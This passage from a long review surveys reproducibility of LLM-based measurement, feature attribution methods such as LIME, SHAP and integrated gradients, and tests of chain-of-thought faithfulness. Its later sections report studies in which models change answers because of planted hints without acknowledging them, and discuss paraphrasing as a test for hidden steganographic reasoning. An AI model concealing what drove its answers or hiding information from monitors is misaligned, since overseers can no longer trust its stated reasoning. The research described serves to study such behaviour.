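where β* is the coefficient with correct labels and λ is the coefficient from a regression of the labelling errors on the same explanatory variables. Suppose that large and small companies are equally likely to file positive reports, at 50% each. A model labels small companies perfectly but marks an extra 10% of large companies' filings as positive. If half of the companies are large, its overall accuracy is 95%, yet the researcher will find a 10-point difference that does not exist. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the same warning about models with 95% accuracy.

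Researchers disagree about how much harm random variation between runs does in practice. Kim reports that in financial economics, measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance. *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) found that combining three to five runs greatly improved consistency, and its simulations suggest that statistical conclusions in finance and accounting are robust to the remaining variation. Combining runs of one model reduces random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

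Switching to a different model may change a measurement more than rerunning the same one. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had different models score the same transcripts and found an average correlation of 0.52 between them. About a third of the variation in a typical score came from the text. The paper also cites Baumann and colleagues, who retested published kinds of analysis with different models and prompts and found that 31% of hypotheses led to an incorrect conclusion. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects by deliberately choosing the model and prompt.

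### What to report, and how close a replication should be

Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages (the data and code that accompany a published paper), with guidance for authors and for journals' data editors.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that researchers who use text-generating models report the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the software, and the date of access if they used an online service. It also recommends that they release the data and, where possible, the code, and that they run the task several times and report the variation. Some commercial services silently ignore a temperature setting, so it would be sensible to state whether the service applied it.

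Data editors also need a rule for deciding whether a replication has succeeded. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) suggests that coefficients should stay within, for example, 1% of the published value, and that a larger change is a sign that the analysis itself is unstable. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* instead recommends margins that researchers set in advance, such as two standard deviations around the original average.

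The same result can pass one of these rules and fail the other. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 1.60, averaged over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. A single faithful rerun will fall within two standard deviations about 95% of the time, but within 1% only about a quarter of the time. A weakness of the two-standard-deviation rule is that it makes noisier studies easier to replicate. A journal could address this by also limiting the variation between runs that it accepts in the original study.

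### Whether deterministic output is desirable

Joshi and colleagues argue that a single deterministic run hides much of a model's behaviour. They report that tests with one greedy answer per prompt underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail when someone rewords the request. They also report that sampling many answers reveals some abilities that appear fairly suddenly as models get larger, and that these abilities disappear under greedy decoding. Methods that have a model write several chains of thought and vote on the answer lose their benefit if every chain is the same.

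The argument for testing with sampled replies is most persuasive for rare, dangerous outputs. Suppose a model gives harmful instructions in 1% of its replies to a certain prompt. A test that uses greedy decoding will probably show a harmless reply every time, but a service that samples its replies will produce about 10,000 harmful ones in a million requests with that prompt. Testers need about 300 sampled replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

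Greedy decoding does not necessarily make models less capable. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues found that it generally did better than sampling on most of the tasks they tested. Results for agents were mixed, since DeepSWE-preview did much worse at temperature zero and Devstral-2 did not. For measurement, it matters that the test uses the same settings as the system people will use.

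Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, for regression tests (which check that a software update hasn't broken anything) and for some scientific audits. Suppose an agent issues a wrong refund once in 200 runs. Engineers who can replay the failed run exactly can study it as often as they like, but without a replay they would need about 200 new runs to expect one failure. Fifty successful runs after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired agent would pass all fifty about 78% of the time.

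Sampling variance also complicates an audit of a single decision. If a log records that a model rejected an applicant, and new runs reject that applicant 41% of the time, the record is plausible but could still be false. An exact replay that produces the same text is much stronger evidence that the logged system gave that answer.

Much of this dispute comes from treating greedy decoding and exact repeatability as the same thing. With a deterministic mode such as SGLang's, a tester could draw 1,000 answers with 1,000 recorded seeds, measure how often the model fails, and replay any failure. This removes most of the conflict for people who run their own models. Customers of commercial services that offer no seed can estimate the distribution by sampling, but they cannot reliably replay a particular answer.

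## Methods that score the importance of each input

An exact replay of a rejection can confirm that the model produced it, but can't show which parts of the application counted against the applicant. Feature attribution methods try to show this by giving each part of the input, or feature, a number for its contribution to the output. A feature may be a column in a table, a word or a pixel. For pixels, software usually displays the numbers as a heat map, called a saliency map.

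These methods require the output to be a single number, f(x), such as the probability of a yes. Choosing that number is a separate problem when the model samples its answer. Three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, can give different scores for the same model and input because they define importance differently.

Suppose that a model gives an applicant with a licence and relevant experience a 0.8 probability of an interview. Someone edits the application and runs the model again:

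- With the licence only, the probability is 0.3.
- With the experience only, it is 0.2.
- With neither, it is 0.1.

The licence and the experience do much more together than separately, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

### LIME: a simple formula that imitates the model nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works in five steps:

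1. Describe the input as a list of items that are present, such as the words of a text or the patches of a picture.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of items removed. In a picture, removing a patch means turning it grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from the items present. Its coefficients are the explanation.

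In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list that marks each of its items as 1 if present and 0 if removed. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complicated formulas, for example by allowing at most ten words.

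With two items, there are only four possible copies. If all four have equal weight, the best linear formula gives the licence 0.40 and the experience 0.30. If the weight falls tenfold with each missing item, the scores become 0.56 and 0.46. As the weighting gets narrower, they approach 0.6 and 0.5, which are the drops in probability from removing only the licence or only the experience. The user's choice of σ therefore changes the scores even when there is no sampling error.

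Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so that they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of these words. They also note that LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because no list of present and absent image patches can express the reason.

### SHAP: an average over every order of arrival

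*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

If the licence comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The experience adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.1 and 0.8.

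For M features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up in this way, only the Shapley values have three properties. The scores and the starting value must sum to the output being explained, missing features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this theorem assumes v is already defined. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose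 how to define v(S).

SHAP's original definition fills in the missing features with values typical given the known ones. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), most software instead draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. Suppose two columns of a table always match, with 0 and 1 equally common, and the model returns the first column's value and ignores the second. For a row with 1 in both, the original definition gives each column 0.25, because knowing either one reveals the other. The common software version gives the first column 0.5 and the second 0. This describes the model's arithmetic better, but computing it requires running the model on rows that never occur in the data.

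The number of sets is another difficulty, since 20 features already have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear formula, as LIME does. It replaces LIME's distance-based weight with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features present and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, each set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and each set of two gets 0.125. So a copy with almost everything removed counts as much as one with almost nothing removed, whereas LIME concentrates on copies close to the original.

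### Integrated gradients: the slope along a path

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. It is a natural importance score, but it can be zero for an input that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

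Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes how, in practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over a user-chosen number of equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 runs of the network are enough.

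They suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition. The formula gives a score of zero to any input number that equals its baseline value, so with this baseline a black pixel never receives credit, even if the network recognises an animal by its black stripes.

SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

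| Method | Question it answers | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple formula best imitates the model on altered copies of this input? | How to remove an item, the width of the neighbourhood, the length of the explanation, the number of copies |
| SHAP | How much does each feature add on the way from a reference output to this one, averaged over all orders? | How to fill in missing features, the reference data, the number of sets to sample |
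| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline builds up along each input on a straight path? | The baseline, the number of steps |

### Explanations that change between runs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, and Kernel SHAP usually draws its sets of features and its reference examples at random. Either method can therefore explain the same prediction differently when run again, even if the model is deterministic. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because it gives nearby copies more weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and argues that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME.

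In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured the noise in Kernel SHAP. They trained one neural network on a table of 30 measurements from breast tumours, then ran Kernel SHAP on the unchanged network 20 times with different reference examples. With 50 reference examples per run, 47 of the 435 possible pairs of features swapped places in the importance ranking more than 10% of the time. The number of such pairs fell to 18 with 200 reference examples per run.

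Fixing the seed makes a sampling-based explanation repeatable, but every run then has the same sampling error. Drawing more samples reduces that error, but not the differences caused by the choice of baseline or by how the software fills in missing features. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline uses no random draws, so repeated runs differ only through numerical effects.

### What complete and linear scores cannot show

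People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither reading is safe for a large class of methods. The class consists of all methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output on the baseline: Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline.
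- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_p(x_p), then feature j's score is the one the method would give it for f_j alone.

The common software implementation of SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions on the model's smoothness. LIME and the plain gradient do not. Sundararajan and colleagues use "linearity" for a different property, which is that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

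With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score. Take two models:

f1(x) = x and f2(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. If x rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1, but the second's falls to 3.3 − 2.42 = 0.88. An applicant who increased x because of its positive score would do better under the first model and worse under the second. A score of zero can also mislead. The function x − x² is 0 at both 0 and 1, so x scores zero, but raising x to 1.1 changes the output to −0.11.

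The theorem generalises this. Choose an input, a feature and a small interval around that feature's value, then choose any two ways in which the output might respond within the interval, such as rising and falling. Someone sees only the attribution and has to decide which of the two responses the model has. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of recognising the first response correctly, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of recognising the second. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

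specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 on one and 0 on the other. No rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guesses like these.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the small interval, which is true of a black image or of nearly any training set. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in the chosen way inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition. Under these assumptions, one can construct a model with any desired local behaviour and any desired score. For example, a model could equal x between 0.8 and 1.2, then rise in a straight line to 6 as x falls from 0.8 to 0. Its score at x = 1 would be 1 − 6 = −5, although raising x a little raises the output.

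This result concerns guarantees and does not imply that SHAP is wrong about half of all real models. For a linear model, SHAP gets the direction right. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the response and whether the response was substantial. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test treated each pixel as a feature, which is a demanding test for importance maps that people normally read by region.

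### Changing the input and running the model again

An employer who wants to know the model's output at x = 1.1 can run the model at that value, which works better than an attribution because it measures the output directly. A complete score combines the model's behaviour near the input with its behaviour at a baseline that may be far away, and the two cannot be separated using the score alone.

The gradient also distinguishes f1 from f2, since their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1. But a slope describes only very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues propose repeated queries, and they calculate how many are needed. Suppose that the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If n queries at random points within distance δ look for an effect of size ε, they find it with probability

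1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

and never report an effect where there is none. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, ten queries find the effect more than 99% of the time.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In their example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 queries to find over 90% of effects of that size. Queries also reveal only the effects of changes that somebody thought to try. An attribution method that scores every feature at once can suggest which changes to test.

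### Random weights and disagreeing methods

Before these theorems, the best-known warning about saliency maps was *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018). It tested whether the maps changed when the weights of trained image networks were replaced with random numbers, starting at the output end. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation to produce cleaner pictures, hardly changed while the layers near the output were being randomised. They still traced the edges of objects, so they could look convincing without depending on much of what the network had learned.

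Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) supported this result theoretically by showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Binder and colleagues (2022) later found weaknesses in the test itself. While only the upper layers are random, strong signals from the lower layers still tend to influence the output strongly, so even a good map may change only moderately. Maps of pure noise, however, pass easily. The test can therefore expose a method that ignores part of the network, but it is a poor way to rank methods. Untrained networks are also a useful control for methods that read a network's internal activity.

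*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered. The data scientists in the study commonly resolved such conflicts with ad hoc rules. A later proof by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju helps explain the conflicts. As Bilodeau and colleagues summarise it, the proof shows that for any method of a broad type that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, there is some neighbourhood in which the method's scores do not match the model. Methods that suit different neighbourhoods can therefore disagree even when the software has no errors.

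Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are correct either. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly about f1 and f2, but neither gives any information about what happens at 1.1. The baseline can matter as much as the method. Bilodeau and colleagues found in their tests that integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with each feature's minimum value. They found no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge.

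### Rankings that change when developers retrain the model

Caraker and colleagues prove a different kind of impossibility. When features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking matches each model's own importance scores, and a stable one stays the same when developers retrain the model. Complete here means only that the ranking orders every pair of features without ties.

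The proof is short. If training can produce one model in which income scores above debt and another in which debt scores above income, a stable ranking must put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof needs only this assumption, so the practical importance of the result depends on how often training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues argue that training must produce them when two features are symmetric in the data and the training algorithm has a random element and no built-in preference between them. They used a computer to check several hundred formal statements behind the argument, which verifies the deductions but not whether real data meet the assumptions.

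Their experiments show that correlation between two inputs is not enough to make their order of importance unstable. They trained 50 models on the breast tumour data using XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the ranking 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the time. In a set of 32,581 loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. Across 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair whose order changed more than 10% of the time.

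This can affect the reasons people receive for a decision. In a simulation with five correlated measures of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected loan applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the choice of model.

The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP scores of many retrained models and report a tie when two features can't be separated. According to the paper's summary, 25 models will bring the rate of swaps below 1%, but in its results for the two measurements of tumour size, the rate is 29.8% with 25 models and zero with 50. That experiment had only 50 models in total, so the zero may mean only that every average contained the same models.

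The two impossibility results are easy to confuse. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the scores for one fixed model reveal how it responds to changes. Caraker and colleagues take each model's scores as given and ask whether a single ranking can match the scores of many models. An employer with one finished model could compute its SHAP scores exactly and get the same ranking every day, so the second result would not affect an account of that model. Because of the first result, the scores would still be an unreliable guide to what the applicant should change. The 2026 paper adds to the confusion by wrongly crediting Bilodeau and colleagues with a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both properties.

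### Words that change each other's meaning

For a language model, the features are usually words or tokens. A 500-token prompt has about 3 × 10^150 subsets, too many for an exact Shapley calculation over individual tokens, so users have to sample subsets or group the tokens into sentences. They also have to decide how to represent a missing word. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives an empty text as a possible baseline for judging sentiment. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a zero embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network). But a prompt with random words deleted is rarely grammatical, and a zero embedding does not correspond to any word. In both cases, the explanation depends partly on how the model handles input unlike its training data.

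Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that vary continuously, and they say that the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem does not directly apply to deletions. The practical problem still arises, because words interact. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities that a review is positive:

| Text | Probability |
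|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.45 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

The Shapley value of "bad" is −0.075, the average of −0.40, when it comes first, and +0.25, when it follows "not". By this score, "bad" is evidence against a positive review, but deleting it from "not bad" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.70 to 0.45. A single score per word has to average over contexts that the reader may not care about, such as "bad" without "not".

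Retraining may also affect explanations of text. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small, older language model, to classify film reviews, using five different seeds. They scored each word by attention, the weight the network's layers gave it when combining information from different words. In ten test sentences, 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring words, including "not" and "bad", changed order by score more than 10% of the time. With five models and 59 pairs, this is weak evidence, and Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary. Attention weights are also not SHAP values, and the result is little guide to current models that generate long answers.

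Attribution is more complicated for generated text because the earlier tokens of an answer are also features. In the invented job application, an attribution for the verdict could credit mostly the word "strong" earlier in the answer. That would be accurate, but it would not show what in the application led to that word.

### Faults that attributions have found

Attributions have a better record when the user has a specific task and checks the result. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on an old collection of online discussions to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new set of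 web pages about the same two subjects.

A version trained after the researchers had removed many of these misleading words scored 88.6% on the old test but 69.0% on the web pages. Most people who saw LIME's explanations of both classifiers side by side correctly picked the second as the better one, although the first had scored higher on the old test. Explanations from a much simpler method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also helped people choose the better classifier, though less often. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning improved the faulty classifier by marking words for removal in three rounds. Each round took one person 3.6 minutes on average, so improving a classifier took just under 11 minutes in total.

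The same paper is the source of a well-known example in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues built in this fault on purpose, though the story is sometimes retold as an accidental discovery. To test whether people would notice, they trained the classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause before seeing LIME's explanations and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

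In both cases, the explanations only had to draw attention to something suspicious, which people could then test by other means, such as new data. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about the harder task of predicting how the output would respond to a particular change, and they advise defining the task first and then choosing a method that has been shown to perform it.

Completeness is also useful when the question is about a difference from a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues mention models that set insurance premiums. If a customer's premium is £500 and the reference customer's is £400, complete scores for the customer's features add up to the £100 difference. The insurer still has to justify the choice of reference customer, and should not tell the customer that changing a feature would save the amount of that feature's score.

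## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning can be trusted

A language model can also describe its reasoning in words, which are easier to read than a table of scores. A chain of thought can influence the answer because it becomes part of the network's input, but an explanation that the employer requests after the verdict comes too late to do so.

The software produces the later explanation by putting the application, the verdict and the question "Why?" into one text and having the network continue it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that the same process produced the verdict, and argue that this process has no access to information about how the verdict was reached. The network does process the application again, so its calculations may still contain information about what influenced the verdict, but nothing in the procedure ensures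 that the explanation reflects it.

Like the chain of thought, the later explanation is sampled, so two requests to explain the same verdict can give different reasons.

Researchers often treat chains of thought as explanations anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used them, 244 also presented them as a way to make models interpretable.

### Planting a hint

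The most common test of a chain of thought plants a known influence and checks whether the chain mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many chains of thought in these cases mention the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and 70 of the chains mention it, the rate is 70%.

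*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing models' explanations with hints to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that models changed their answers because of features in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning those features in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

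Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. The models answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

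These rates depend heavily on who decides what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure counted any chain containing certain key phrases as acknowledging the hint, and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list and added no text for a chain to mention.

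| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

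Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. But the professor hint has the highest faithfulness rate under the second procedure, so this conclusion isn't secure. The two procedures probably differ most on chains that mention the professor, then argue for the answer on other grounds. Whether such a chain counts as faithful depends partly on how faithfulness is defined.

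Different definitions of acknowledgement may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement, that his hints were more explicit, and that the provider may have updated the model.

Each request ran only once, at temperature zero, through a commercial service. As the Feynman experiment showed, answers can change under these conditions without any hint. Suppose that 6% of answers would change on a rerun and that a third of those changes, or 2% of all runs, landed on the hinted option. For MiniMax-M2.5, whose answers moved to the hinted option in 20.2% of runs, about a tenth of the supposed effects would then be noise, and a chain that didn't mention the hint in those cases would have omitted nothing relevant. Repeated runs with and without the hint would measure its effect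 on the probability of each answer.

They would also help with the cases the test discards. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many didn't mention the cue. That omission is harmless if the cue had no effect, but a cue could lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.6 and still leave most answers unchanged.

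People who see only the final answer get much less information. A rough keyword count in Young's study found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as models suppressing what they had recognised, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap is weak evidence of concealment.

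Models can also give unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the contradiction suggests that something other than the stated facts produced the yes answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful in this study, but not completely.

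*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hint tests need models that follow hints, and that the strongest models increasingly ignore them. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest reports do include scores for unfaithful thinking. The scores show that unfaithful thinking persists but is declining in more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and developers use different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable.

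### Editing the reasoning

Another test is to change the chain of thought itself and see whether the answer changes. In the invented job application, replacing "strong" with "weak" lowers the chance of a yes from 0.8 to 0.1. This shows that the word influences the answer, but not why the model wrote it.

The largest recent experiment of this type is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models had solved and cut each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they made one of seven changes:

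- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters scattered through the last step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of the last step
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the beginning of a chain of thought about something else

The model then continued from the altered text eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct. In most conditions, the models were robust on nearly every problem. Results on science and logic problems were similar.

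This doesn't show that the written reasoning was irrelevant. The answer would survive edits to the chain if the question alone determined it, but also if the model corrected the damage in the text that followed. Von Recum and colleagues found many such corrections. After a false fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The Wikipedia paragraph made chains between 53% and 665% longer, depending on the model, not counting the paragraph itself. The models could also already solve all the problems, which made recovery more likely.

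A stricter test would require the model to answer immediately after its chain of thought is edited. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, inserted mistakes into and paraphrased the chains of thought of Claude models. According to Young, they found that how much the chain influenced the answer varied substantially between tasks.

Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' main experiment, even though it preserved the meaning. Davies and Bearman describe paraphrasing as a test for steganography, in which the exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see. A drop in accuracy would be a sign of this, but von Recum and colleagues explain the drop more simply, by a change in style. Expressions of doubt fell from about 15% of sentences to about 8%, the models continued in the more confident style, and seven of the nine wrote shorter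 chains. So a change in the answer proves that the text had an effect, but the effect may come from its tone.

### Asking for reasons afterwards

Researchers test an explanation given after the answer by checking whether it correctly predicts what the model does on other inputs, since editing the explanation can't change an answer already given. For example, they might ask a model to rewrite a review so that the model would classify it the opposite way, then check in a new conversation whether it does. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used similar consistency checks and found that the results depended strongly on the model and the dataset.

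Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Two heart patients might differ only in age, for instance. A second model saw the first model's diagnosis for one patient and had to predict its diagnosis for the other, with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

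(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions about a model's behavior from 80% to 86%, it scores 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained some information about how they decided. Random variation limits the possible score, because even a perfect account can't make an inconsistent model fully predictable. One Qwen model scored 36% when the highest achievable score was about 78%, so randomness wasn't the main reason it fell short of 100%.

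Depending on the model that wrote them, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

This is the best evidence in favour of models' explanations, but the researchers varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so the scores don't isolate explanations given afterwards. Much of the benefit also didn't depend on the model explaining itself, since explanations from a model in another family that had given the same answer were 88% to 95% as useful. The remaining advantage was consistent across all five model families and suggests limited self-knowledge.

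In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) tried to tie explanations more closely to answers. Their system first writes a compact chain of reasoning, then generates the answer and the explanation from it separately, so that neither can be adapted to fit the other. They trained small models to imitate simple classifiers. On one task, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave answers and explanations that agreed 47% of the time without the shared reasoning, about what chance would give, and 99.5% of the time with it. However, they supplied the correct reasoning for training, and nobody has it for most real decisions.

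Employers should also be wary of these explanations because they can be convincing even when the model's answer is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments that found this, and suggest treating an explanation as an argument to check. For example, a recruiter given the explanation "She lacks the required licence" can look for the licence, whether or not its absence led to the rejection. This approach helps the applicant less, because she wants to know why she was rejected.

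### What models predict about themselves

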